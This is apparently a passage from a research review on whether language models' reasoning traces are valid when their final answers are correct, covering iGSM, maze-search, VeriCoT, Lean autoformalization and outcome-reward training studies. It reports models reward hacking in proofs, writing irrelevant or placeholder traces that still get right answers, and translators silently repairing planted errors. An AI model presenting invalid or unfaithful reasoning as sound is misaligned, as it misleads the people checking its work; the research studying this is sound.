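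*Reasoning Jury* (2026) separates fatal defects from lesser ones. A panel of AI models examined traces by Nemotron 3 Super on the 2026 AIME and found an average of 0.99 defects per trace with a correct answer, of which 0.17 were fatal. Since one trace can contain several fatal defects, at most 17% of these traces had one by the panel's count.

### Why the rates are not comparable

The studies' marking rules differ most on missing justification and on harmless errors.

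| Study | Missing justification | False statement with no effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| *Curing Miracle Steps* | Counts | Counts, unless the model corrects it |
| *Examining False Positives* | Counts if an essential step is missing | Annotators may ignore it if minor |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | Does not count | Counts, even if the model corrects it |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | Counts if the deduction is obviously invalid | Does not count |
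| Ren and colleagues | Counts if it replaces the step that the problem is there to test | Does not count |

The measured rate of flawed reasoning also depends on the judge. In a second run of the Putnam study, a newer AI judge flagged 17 of R1's 172 correct answers, whereas human review had confirmed only 2 of the first judge's flags.

Using the same benchmark does not make these rates comparable. On MATH, the reported rates are 8% for Minerva, 14% for the two versions of the small Qwen3 model, and 17% to 41% for the ten models that ReasonEval scored. Minerva, the oldest of these models, has the lowest rate, but this does not mean it reasoned best.

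### What these studies cannot show about training

None of these studies followed a single model through training, and comparisons between models mix the effects of training with other differences. Xia and colleagues, for instance, compared WizardMath models, which were trained with reinforcement learning, with Abel models, which were not. At 70 billion parameters, WizardMath had the lower false positive rate (17% against 20%), but at 7 billion its rate was slightly higher (34% against 32%). They conclude that reinforcement learning helps once a model is strong enough, but the two families also learned from different example solutions, which could explain such small gaps.

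Ren and colleagues compared successive versions of commercial models and found that hacking fell from 50% to 37% of solutions across three GPT versions and from 21% to 13% across three Gemini versions. In Claude Opus, it fell from 50% to 20% between versions 4.5 and 4.7, then rose to 35% in version 4.8. These figures do not isolate the effect of outcome rewards, because developers can change the training data, the methods and the model itself between versions.

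The Putnam pairs come closest to a before-and-after comparison. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 from the same base model, and R1 solved more problems with a lower rate of shortcuts. This counts against the idea that training a model to reason always makes its traces worse, especially if the additional problems R1 solved were harder, which would tend to raise its shortcut rate. But 3 cases against 2 are too few to measure a change, and V3 also had further training after the base model.

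Following one model through training can mean judging many thousands of traces, which is slow and expensive to do by hand. On synthetic problems, a program can check every step instead.

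## Experiments with reasoning that a program can check

Early evidence that invalid reasoning can still be useful came from prompts. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) rewrote the worked examples in a prompt so that the steps no longer led logically to the answers. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The rewritten solution subtracts 32 from 42, adds 35 and takes away an unexplained 6 to reach the correct answer, 39. With valid examples, OpenAI's InstructGPT correctly answered 48.5% of a sample of GSM8K school mathematics questions. Accuracy was 39.5% with invalid examples and 15.4% with examples that showed only answers. Relevance mattered more than validity, since accuracy fell to 11.0% when the steps in the examples used numbers and wording unrelated to their questions.

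Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, found a similar pattern for OpenAI's Codex on 23 difficult tasks. On average, invalid examples worked nearly as well as valid ones. They also found that the published examples for at least three of the tasks already contained errors, including one that gave (−61) × (−3) as 123.

Both experiments changed only the examples that a model reads. When Wang and colleagues read the traces that InstructGPT wrote, almost all of those with correct answers were valid, even when the examples it had been given were invalid. They suggest that the model mainly picked up the format from the examples and had already learned to reason in earlier training. Other researchers have since trained models on artificial problems, where a program can check every step the model writes.

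### An iGSM problem and its dependency graph

Puduppully and colleagues used iGSM, a generator of school-style word problems that Ye and colleagues had built to study how language models reason. One of its problems gives four facts:

- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine).
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
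- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.

The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means that only the remainder after division by 23 counts, so 21 + 18 = 39 becomes 16. The generator also supplies a reference trace:

| Symbol | Quantity | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| w | Ilea per manatee | 18 |
| A | Manatees per salt marsh | 3 + w = 21 |
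| Q | Salivary glands per manatee | A = 21 |
| m | Organs per manatee | Q + w = 16 |
| z | Organs per salt marsh | A × m = 14 |

The dependency graph has a node for each quantity and an arrow from it to each quantity computed from it. Here, arrows run from w to A and m, from A to Q and z, from Q to m, and from m to z. The walruses are not connected to the question, so the reference trace leaves them out. No sentence in the problem defines organs per manatee or organs per salt marsh, so the solver has to work out, for example, that a manatee's organs are its ilea plus its salivary glands.

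A program reads the model's trace and accepts it as valid if it passes four checks:

1. Each step uses only symbols that earlier steps defined.
2. Each step uses exactly the quantities that the dependency graph prescribes.
3. The arithmetic is correct modulo 23.
4. The trace ends by defining the quantity in the question.

Suppose a model computes organs per manatee as A + w instead of Q + w. Since A and Q are both 21, the step still gives 16 and the final answer is still 14. The arithmetic is correct, but the step now adds manatees to ilea, so it fails the second check.

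### Valid traces become rarer on longer problems

Puduppully and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. Every training trace was valid and contained no unnecessary steps, and the models learned by imitating these traces, with no outcome reward. The test set had 4,096 problems at each length. Problems with more than 15 operations were out of distribution, meaning longer than any in training.

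| Operations | Accuracy | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 4,047 | 20 (0.5%) |
| 20 | 83.3% | 3,410 | 256 (7.5%) |
| 23 | 58.0% | 2,376 | 750 (31.6%) |

Within the training range, correct answers almost always had valid traces. At 23 operations, between 29% and 32% of correct answers had invalid traces in each of three training runs, one of which was twice as long as the others.

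The published counts also give v, the share of all traces that are valid, and b, the chance that an invalid trace ends in a right answer. As the number of operations rose from 15 to 23, v fell from 99% to 42%. The value of b was 41% at 15 operations and 32% at both 20 and 23, though the 41% is based on only 49 invalid traces. False positives multiplied because invalid traces became more common, not because they were more likely to end in a right answer. This differs from the process in which outcome rewards raise b during training. Accuracy also fell, but more slowly than validity.

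At 23 operations, the program could not parse 352 of the 750 invalid traces, and 14 more misused a symbol. None failed because of arithmetic. The other 384 looked fine on their own but conflicted with the problem, in 377 cases because a step used the wrong quantity. The answer survived these 377 errors in four ways:

| Why the answer was still right | Traces |
|---|---|
| The step produced the right value anyway | 234 |
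| A later step multiplied the wrong value by zero | 119 |
| The wrong value reached the answer but made no difference | 20 |
| No later step used the wrong value | 4 |

In one case where the wrong value did not affect the answer, the model calculated that a national park had 15 animals instead of 6. The number of zebra paddocks in a second park was 5 more than this total, and the answer was 9 times the difference between the two numbers. That difference is 5 whatever the total is, so the model still got the right answer.

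Some of the other failures may be notation errors. In one trace, the model defined a lowercase u but then used an undefined capital U. If only the 384 traces that conflict with the problem counted as invalid, 16% of correct answers at 23 operations would have an invalid trace.

### Training on swapped and shuffled traces

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on deliberately damaged traces that still ended with the correct answer. In one version, they paired each problem with the trace of an unrelated problem. In another, they shuffled the tokens in the first part of the trace and left the remaining sentences intact. The table gives the accuracy of each model's answers.

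| Traces in training | Mixed lengths up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

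The model that learned from swapped traces never wrote a valid one. In a problem about the number of bones a shark has, it wrote about canned peas and canned broth and then gave the correct answer, 11. Its accuracy was 82%, lower than that of the model with no trace. Most of the test problems were short, and both models solved nearly all of those with up to four operations. At 15 operations, the model with swapped traces scored barely above the roughly 15% it could have gotten by always answering 0. The experiment shows that a small model can solve short problems without useful written steps and that an irrelevant trace can accompany a right answer, but it does not show that irrelevant traces help.

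Shuffled traces did help. The model with 30% of sentences shuffled solved 75% of problems with 15 operations, three times as many as the model without traces. No trace from either shuffled model passed the checks, because each began with a scrambled block. The sentences after the block were well formed, so the model could still write down intermediate results and use them. A trace that fails the checks can therefore still contain much useful calculation.

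The study also re-examined a claim that these models plan. Ye and colleagues had based this claim on their models computing only the quantities a question needed, but the models' training traces did the same. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its traces for 15-operation problems had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% before this change to the training data.

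They also kept the text of a problem but changed the question to ask about another quantity. The model trained on minimal traces then sometimes computed quantities needed only for the original question. For standard problems with 20 operations, the share of correct answers that included unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. This suggests that part of the apparent planning was a habit of computing towards the usual end of the problem. But the habit explains only a small part of the behaviour on new questions, since more than 96% of these traces had no unnecessary steps.

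### Limits of the iGSM results

The models have 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and were trained only on iGSM. Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying the percentages to leading commercial models.

Faulty reasoning is more likely to reach the correct answer by luck in arithmetic modulo 23 than in ordinary school mathematics. There are only 23 possible values, so a wrong calculation often gives the right value, and multiplying by zero removes any error in the other number. The correct answer is 0 in 14% to 16% of problems.

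The checker makes errors because it checks which quantities a step uses but not how the step combines them. In one problem, the model had to multiply the number of each animal by that animal's bone count. It instead multiplied the number of crocodiles by the lizard's bone count and the number of lizards by the crocodile's. The trace passed every check, even though the model answered 22 instead of 20. If a similar mix-up happened to give the right answer, the checker would count the trace as valid, so the true rate of false positives could be higher than reported.

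The retrained models are also weaker than the ones they were meant to reproduce. Ye and colleagues reported that their model got both the answer and the trace right on 76.8% of problems with 23 operations, against 39.7% for the main model in the new study. At most about 23% of their model's correct answers could therefore have been false positives, which would require it to have answered all the other problems correctly with invalid traces. The 31.6% figure is therefore specific to the retrained models.

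### Mazes and search traces

Other experiments used mazes instead of arithmetic. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 380 million parameters to find a path through a grid of 30 by 30 squares. The training traces recorded the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps an open list of squares it has found but not yet explored. It repeatedly picks the square with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance to the goal, closes it, and adds its free neighbours to the list. The trace records each added square as a "create" entry and each closed square as a "close" entry, with the square's coordinates and both distances.

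To check a model's trace, a program replays the entries one by one. It rejects the trace if an entry moves into a wall, creates a square that isn't next to the last closed one, or closes a square that isn't on the open list. The path the search produces must also match the model's final answer. Any legal path to the goal counts as a correct answer, even a long one.

Some models learned from mazes without loops, and others from cave-like mazes that can contain loops. Each row of the table gives results on new mazes of the type used in training.

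| Mazes | Traces in training | Correct paths | Correct paths with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | – |
| Without loops | From the same maze | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Without loops | From another maze | 83.3% | 0% |
| Cave-like | From the same maze | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Cave-like | From another maze | 89.1% | 0% |

As with iGSM, validity fell faster than accuracy outside the training range. In a smaller experiment, the training traces had between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in this range, the model found a correct path 67.8% of the time, and 87.9% of those paths had a valid trace. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it found a correct path 16.2% of the time, and 51.8% of those paths had a valid trace. On mazes easier than any in training, 93.2% of the correct paths had a valid trace.

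The check is very strict for traces this long. Each entry takes five tokens, so a trace of 4,000 tokens has about 800 entries. If errors occurred independently, an error rate below one per thousand entries would be enough to invalidate half of such traces. An invalid trace may match A* almost perfectly except for one bad entry, and the study's percentages do not distinguish such traces from those that go wrong everywhere.

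In iGSM, the swapped traces were worse than no trace, but in mazes without loops they raised accuracy from 10% to 83%. They also beat valid traces by a wide margin in the cave-like mazes, so irrelevant text did help here. Valmeekam and colleagues think that consistency matters more than meaning. When they swapped only some of the training traces, accuracy first fell, then recovered as the proportion of swapped traces approached 100%. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the results differ on harder problems because new types of maze change the layout of a fixed-size grid, whereas longer iGSM problems need more calculations in sequence, which depend more on the content of the trace.

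After further training with outcome rewards, the share of valid chains of thought stayed near 98% for the model trained on mazes without loops. For the model trained on cave-like mazes, it fell from 81% to 43% as accuracy rose.

### Question answering with two steps

Models trained from scratch on puzzles may behave differently from models already trained on language. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, therefore fine-tuned existing Llama and Qwen models to answer questions about short texts. They reduced the reasoning to two steps that a program can check: naming the type of question and picking out the facts that answer it. In one example, the question is where a man worked during his time at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. The type is "during", and the relevant fact is that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964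 to 1975.

For each question, the researchers built a correct trace and an incorrect one that gave the wrong type and irrelevant facts. The training answer was always correct, even when the trace was not. The table shows the accuracy of the final answers on three data sets.

| Data set | Model | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTempQA (overlapping events) | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
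| CoTempQA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTempQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO (web searches) | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI (simple stories) | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Training on correct traces beat training on incorrect ones in four of the seven comparisons, including the one with the largest model. The results therefore show that incorrect traces sometimes work as well as correct ones, but not that they do in general. In five of the seven, training on answers alone beat training on correct traces, although a trace is usually expected to help. A task that a model can do without a trace is a weak test of whether the trace's content matters.

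False positives were common. Bhambri and colleagues report a right answer with a wrong trace for 25.7% of all questions in CoTempQA, 32.7% in MARCO and 71.5% in bAbI. Some of these errors are minor. After training on correct traces, Qwen3-1.7B picked the right facts for 79% of CoTempQA questions but named the right type for only 47%. In the Haigazian example, it wrote "equal" instead of "during", then chose the correct fact and gave the correct answer.

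The paper also reports a statistical test that found no significant link between correct traces and correct answers, and concludes that the two are independent. The test covered only models trained on incorrect traces, and failing to detect a link does not prove there is none.

A further experiment trained models on different kinds of trace and had 100 people rate them. For most of the models tested, training on long traces from DeepSeek-R1 gave the most accurate answers, but people found R1's traces the hardest to follow. On a five-point scale for whether the reasoning explained the model's conclusion, R1's traces scored 3.3 and the two-step traces 4.9.

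### Translating ordinary reasoning into logic

The checks described so far work because the researchers designed the problems. To check ordinary text, a system must first translate it into a formal language. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to translate each step of a trace into a logical formula. A program called Z3 then checks whether the formula follows from what the trace has already established.

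In one of their examples, the question is whether Charlie, born in 2005 and living with his parent Bob, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. One step in the trace is that Charlie is at most 18. This follows from his birth year only once the system adds the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. A later step is that children of 18 or under who live with a parent qualify. Z3 confirms that this rule follows from the broader one in the source document, which covers children under 21. A step putting Charlie's age at 15 or less would have failed, because the premises only establish that he is at most 18.

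VeriCoT marks a step as a contradiction if it conflicts with earlier statements, as ungrounded if no suitable premise supports it, and as untranslatable if the language model cannot express it in logic. A trace passes only if every step does. The following results are for traces written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Questions | Correct answers, all traces | Traces that passed | Correct answers, passed traces |
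|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (ProofWriter) | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% |
| Biomedicine (BioASQ) | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% |
| Tax law (SARA) | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% |

A trace that passes VeriCoT's check is more likely to have a correct answer, though by only three percentage points in biomedicine. Low coverage is a larger problem, since in tax law the system verified only about one in six of the traces with correct answers. The rest aren't necessarily invalid, because a trace also fails when the system cannot find a premise or translate a step. The evaluation compares VeriCoT's verdicts with final answers, so it does not measure how often the system misjudges whether a trace is valid.

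VeriCoT can also accept a bad step, because it looks for premises that make each step follow and may choose a bad premise. An AI judge that reviewed the premises accepted 84% of the common-sense ones in tax law and rejected the rest. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT proves only that the translated steps follow from the chosen premises, not that the premises are true or that the translation matches the original text.

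### Translating mathematical proofs into Lean

For mathematics, the usual target language is Lean, which lets a computer check every step of a proof. If a language model translates a flawed argument faithfully, the check should fail at the flaw. But the model can repair the flaw while translating, and then Lean accepts a proof that the original text did not contain.

Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, tested this by planting errors in written proofs. For instance, a correct proof goes from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14, and the altered version has 2x = 16. A faithful translation keeps the 16 so that Lean can reject the step. They counted how often each of seven systems kept the planted error, excluding translations where they could not tell. Five of the systems, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept an altered number or symbol only 6% of the time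 on average. The other two, built for translating proofs, kept it 42% and 26% of the time, but still restored the original text in most cases. One of these, ProofBridge, was given a proof that said to rewrite 4 as 5² and produced Lean code with 2².

When Gui and colleagues deleted the justification for a step, most systems supplied a new one more often than they left the gap visible. The researchers had asked for Lean code that compiles, which may have encouraged repairs, and they suggest that instructions to preserve errors could help. *Magenta* (2026) uses such instructions in its prompt. The translator must formalise the supplied reasoning without correcting, replacing or bypassing its mathematics, and must not invent assumptions to make a false argument work.

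Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, built a system that uses Lean only for individual steps. This avoids a problem with checking whole arguments. If a proof goes from a to b and then from b to c, a powerful Lean prover might get from a to c directly and never notice that b is wrong. FaithSieve works as follows:

1. A language model splits the proof into small steps and gives each a score for how suspicious it looks.
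2. Starting with the earliest suspicious steps, it writes out what each one needs to establish and translates this into Lean.
3. A separate check compares the translation with the original and rejects it if the assumptions, the conclusion or the direction of the argument have changed.
4. A prover tries to prove the translated statement or, if the step looks wrong, to refute it. If it runs out of time, the result is inconclusive.
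5. The system combines the evidence and names the first wrong step, or declares the proof correct.

The test used 350 olympiad-style proofs written by GPT-4o, in which mathematics doctoral students had marked the first error. FaithSieve with GPT-5.4 gave exactly the right verdict on 81.4% of them, compared with 72.3% when GPT-5.4 judged the proofs directly. On 200 university-level proofs, the figures were 84.5% and 75.0%. Only about a third of the small steps in the olympiad proofs were suspicious enough to become candidates for checking in Lean, so the system still relies on the language model to decide which steps to check.

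Mistranslation can cancel the whole benefit. When the researchers loosened the check on translations, accuracy on the olympiad proofs fell to 70.9%, slightly below direct judging. Even the full check is weak at catching bad translations. Two experts reviewed 135 translated statements and judged 20 unfaithful, but the check had accepted 13 of those 20. Some unfaithful translations added assumptions, some weakened the claim, and some were true for trivial reasons.

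Translation is not a problem when the Lean proof is itself the result. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) in the newsletter Understanding AI. The certificate covers only the finished proof, which would be correct even if Claude made invalid deductions in the trace that led to it.

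## Reasoning before and after reinforcement learning

Whether outcome rewards improve a model's traces depends on the task, the size of the model and what researchers measure. Yu and colleagues ran the broadest before-and-after test, training models on 40 kinds of puzzle. Accuracy rose, but on many puzzles the trace affected the answer less after training, or contained less of the information needed to find it. Wang, Wang and colleagues also rewarded only answers in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), but found that the models' proofs were mostly sound after training.

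### Formulas for causal importance and sufficiency

Yu and colleagues turn their truncation test into a score, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). For a trace of T tokens, p_k is the probability that the model gives its original answer when they cut the trace after token k, and p_T is the same probability for the complete trace:

CIR = [JS(p_1, p_T) + JS(p_2, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)] ÷ T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here there are only two outcomes, giving that answer or not, so the formula is short:

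JS(p, q) = h((p + q) ÷ 2) − (h(p) + h(q)) ÷ 2

h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

With base-2 logarithms, JS is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1. The table shows an invented example, the cafeteria question, with four pieces of text instead of single tokens. Model A works out the answer as it writes, while model B gives 9 a high probability from the start.

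| Latest piece of the trace | A: chance of answering 9 | A: JS | B: chance of answering 9 | B: JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There were 23 apples. | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| They used 20, | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0 |
| which left 3. | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 3 + 6 = 9. | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| **CIR (average)** | | **0.30** | | **0.004** |

The paper does not state the base of its logarithms, and natural logarithms would make every value about 30% lower. CIR also depends on where in the trace the model settles on its answer. If the model works out the answer in the first 5% of the trace and spends the rest checking it, CIR cannot exceed 0.05, even if that first 5% was essential.

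For Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), the verifier that reads the trace is GPT-4o-mini:

SR = 1 if the verifier gives the same answer with and without the question, and 0 otherwise

The verifier must follow the trace exactly, without using outside knowledge. Scores from a different verifier, GPT-4.1-mini, correlated with the original scores at above 0.95, so the choice of verifier made little difference.

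### Results on 40 puzzle tasks

The puzzles came from ReasoningGym, a collection of more than 100 tasks, each with a program that scores answers. Yu and colleagues chose 40 that their main model, Qwen2.5-3B, could solve sometimes but not always. They include geometry, small sudokus, sorting words and rotating matrices. Qwen2.5-3B already followed instructions well but had not been trained with verifiable rewards. For each task, the researchers trained it with GRPO on 20,000 examples and allowed up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

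Causal importance (CIR) fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. These counts treat small and large falls alike, but 18 tasks ended with a very low CIR, below 0.1. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains.

Larger gains in accuracy correlated with larger gains in sufficiency (rank correlation 0.57), but not significantly with causal importance (0.17). Tasks with sufficient traces before training tended to have sufficient traces afterward (0.62), and the same pattern was weaker for causal importance (0.40).

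Results for other models were similar but varied with model size. Qwen2.5-1.5B ended with low scores on both measures for most tasks. Qwen2.5-7B still had a CIR near zero on some tasks, but its sufficiency generally improved. Llama 3.2-3B collapsed most severely on futoshiki, a puzzle in which the numbers in a grid must satisfy inequality signs. By the end of training, its whole trace was "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its instructions.

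### Training the same model to answer directly

A low CIR suggests that the model could do without its trace. To test this, Yu and colleagues trained separate models on the same tasks with the same settings, but made them answer immediately. On tasks where both CIR and SR ended training below 0.15, the models that wrote traces were on average about 5 points less accurate than those that answered immediately. On tasks where either measure ended high, the models that wrote traces were 18 points more accurate.

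Matrix manipulation is an example of such a collapse. The model receives a small grid of numbers and a list of operations, such as removing a column, replacing one number with another, or mirroring the grid. After training on outcome rewards, the model was more accurate, but its traces mostly restated the list. One trace listed removing the third column, replacing all 8s with 6s, removing the second row, and the remaining operations without showing any intermediate grids, so it gave the reader no information that wasn't already in the question.

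Written steps may still be useful for such tasks. The researchers took eight tasks with CIR and SR close to zero and first trained the model to imitate a few traces by OpenAI's o3-mini. They left out the final answers so that the model would learn how to write out a solution without learning the solutions themselves. They then applied outcome-reward training as before. The table gives approximate averages at the end of training.

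| o3-mini traces imitated first | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Without the imitation stage, accuracy levelled off at about 30%, but with more traces it reached 50% to 63%. In one matrix problem, a model that had imitated 64 traces reversed the rows 8 5 5 and 7 6 4 and wrote down the results, 5 5 8 and 4 6 7, before cropping the grid. So useful steps existed for these tasks, but outcome rewards alone did not lead the model to them. The paper also reports that rewarding CIR or SR directly, alongside correct answers, raises both.

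### What the two measures leave out

Neither CIR nor SR tests whether the steps are logically valid. The verifier is instructed to follow the trace, so a false step that points clearly to an answer counts towards sufficiency. A false step also has high causal importance if the model depends heavily on it. A correct plan that leaves out the calculation, however, can score zero on sufficiency. Changes in these scores are therefore not evidence that step errors have become more or less common.

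An example in the paper unintentionally illustrates the point. When Yu and colleagues repeated their training on the hardest level of the MATH problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. They present a trace produced after training as an example of clearer, more detailed reasoning. The problem is to find the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|. This region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5) and an area of 4.5.

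The trace instead describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5). Two of these corners lie outside the region. The triangle has a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, so its area also happens to be 4.5. Before training, the trace for this problem stopped after describing the two inequalities. Training made the trace much more specific, and a reader could easily recover the answer from it, but the argument is wrong.

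### Mostly valid proofs from an answer reward

Wang and colleagues checked the logic, using problems from a generator they call ScaleLogic. Each problem lists facts and rules, then offers four statements, only one of which follows. In a simple case, Alice has fur and is a vertebrate, all vertebrates with fur are mammals, and no mammal is a bird, so Alice is not a bird. The real problems replace words like "mammal" and "bird" with invented five-letter words, so a model can't answer from general knowledge.

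The generator builds a full proof for each of the four statements, then breaks three of the proofs by removing or altering one randomly chosen fact or rule, so the wrong options look almost as well supported as the right one and there is no obvious shortcut to the answer. In the version the researchers audited, proofs were up to eight steps deep and used "and", "or", "not" and "for all".

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with a variant of GRPO, rewarding only correct answers in the required format. Accuracy on new problems rose from 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, to 90%. The average response grew from about 1,700 tokens to 5,600. When they instead gave rewards at random, or for the format alone, accuracy stayed near its starting level and responses became shorter.

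For the audit, the trained model answered 500 new problems four times each. A program extracted every plain assertion, such as "Alice is not a bird", from the responses with correct answers, and a theorem prover checked whether each one followed from the problem's facts and rules. The researchers ran the same audit on a copy of the model that had learned by imitating correct proofs.

| | Answer reward only | Imitation of correct proofs |
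|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 2,000 | 1,768 | 1,941 |
| Assertions per response | 50.5 | 6.6 |
| Assertions that follow from the problem | 94.6% | 98.2% |
| Responses that explicitly derive the answer | 96.5% | 97.7% |
| Responses whose earlier assertions entail the answer | 89.4% | 97.7% |

In 89.4% of its correct responses, the model had already established enough to prove its answer. Some of the other 10.6% may also be sound, since the test fails responses that skip steps or correctly eliminate the other three options. Imitation gave cleaner proofs but lowered the model's average score on eight other benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning from 49% to 24%. The answer reward raised that average from 49% to 56%.

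The audit is less strict than it may look. At 50.5 assertions per response, an error rate of 5.4% means almost three wrong assertions in the average correct response. Many may belong to lines of reasoning that the model abandoned, but a rule that rejects a trace for any wrong step could reject a large share of correct responses. The prover also checks whether an assertion is true given the problem, not whether the model had justified it by that point. The program skips hypothetical statements, such as those that begin with "suppose".

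The number of correct answers with a sound proof must have risen during training. The untrained model was right only 34% of the time, so at most 34% of its responses could have been correct with a sound proof. After training, about 79% of all responses had a correct answer that earlier assertions entailed. The share of correct answers that had a sound proof probably rose too, since the untrained model was close to guessing. However, Wang and colleagues did not audit the model before training, so that share could have been higher before training than after.

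### Local coherence on school mathematics

In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO on the ordinary word problems in GSM8K and had GPT-4o label errors in the traces. The labels covered false premises, false rules (including missing steps), arithmetic mistakes and badly formatted answers. The researchers call a trace without such errors coherent. They distinguish coherence from validity, which they considered impractical to check at scale.

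Coherence improved with training. On problems that the model solved both before and after training, up to 96% of the later traces were free of labelled errors, more than before training. On problems that it solved only after training, the figure was about 85%. The paper's comparison of this figure with 0% for the untrained model is uninformative, because the measure counts only traces with correct answers and the untrained model had none on these problems. When the model gave several responses to a problem, the problem counted as coherent if at least one correct response was free of labelled errors.

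GPT-4o was also a poor judge of these errors, matching human labels on only 57.8% of a test set. Half of the traces in that set had no errors, so a judge that always answered "no error" would have scored 50%. Missed formatting errors account for some of the shortfall. Samineni and colleagues conclude that better coherence does not guarantee a valid solution. This is true by definition, but they did not measure how often coherent traces had invalid solutions.

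A later experiment with the same model and problems suggests the opposite. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) found that outcome rewards raised accuracy from 33% to 54%, while the share of valid traces fell from 56% to 40%. However, they assessed validity on only 45 questions, so the fall amounts to about seven traces and could be due to chance. The two papers do not settle whether outcome rewards improve a very small model's reasoning on school mathematics.

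### Error signals inside a model during training

Training could also change how a model represents mistakes internally. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed OLMo-2-1B through 13 checkpoints (saved versions) from its outcome-reward training. They took the model's correct solutions to GSM8K problems, planted an error in an early step, for instance by adding 3 to a number, and had the model continue from there. At each checkpoint, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activations, to distinguish traces with a planted error from clean ones.

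First-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3% over the 13 checkpoints, but the probes' ability to detect errors hardly changed. Their AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random trace with an error above a random clean one, stayed between 0.80 and 0.84, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Another probe, used to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones, reached 0.93 at the final answer but was near chance on the reasoning steps. Bangera and Gupta conclude that training changed how the model produces answers but not how it represents arithmetic errors.

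They found no sign that the model lost the ability to solve problems. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 94.5% of 128 sampled problems at the first checkpoint and 96.9% at the last, a difference of three problems. They take this as proof that the model had the knowledge from the start, although with so many attempts, some correct answers may be lucky guesses.

The result is little evidence of whether the written traces became more valid, because nobody graded them. A model could make fewer mistakes without getting better at representing a mistake when one is present. The gain from training was also only 3.3 points, and the first checkpoint came after 200 steps, so the study would miss any earlier change. In some layers, the probes already scored about 0.98, which left almost no room for improvement.

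### Differences that could explain the disagreement

Whether a model still writes out its reasoning after training may depend on its initial ability. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 to calculate probabilities in networks of ten linked variables. Before training, all three tried to work through the calculation, but the 3B model rarely succeeded. After training, it often gave an answer with no calculation. The 7B and 32B models still wrote out their calculations, more often handled one or two variables at a time, and made fewer errors in deriving formulas. An AI judge counted these errors, and its verdicts matched one researcher's in 25 of 30 cases.

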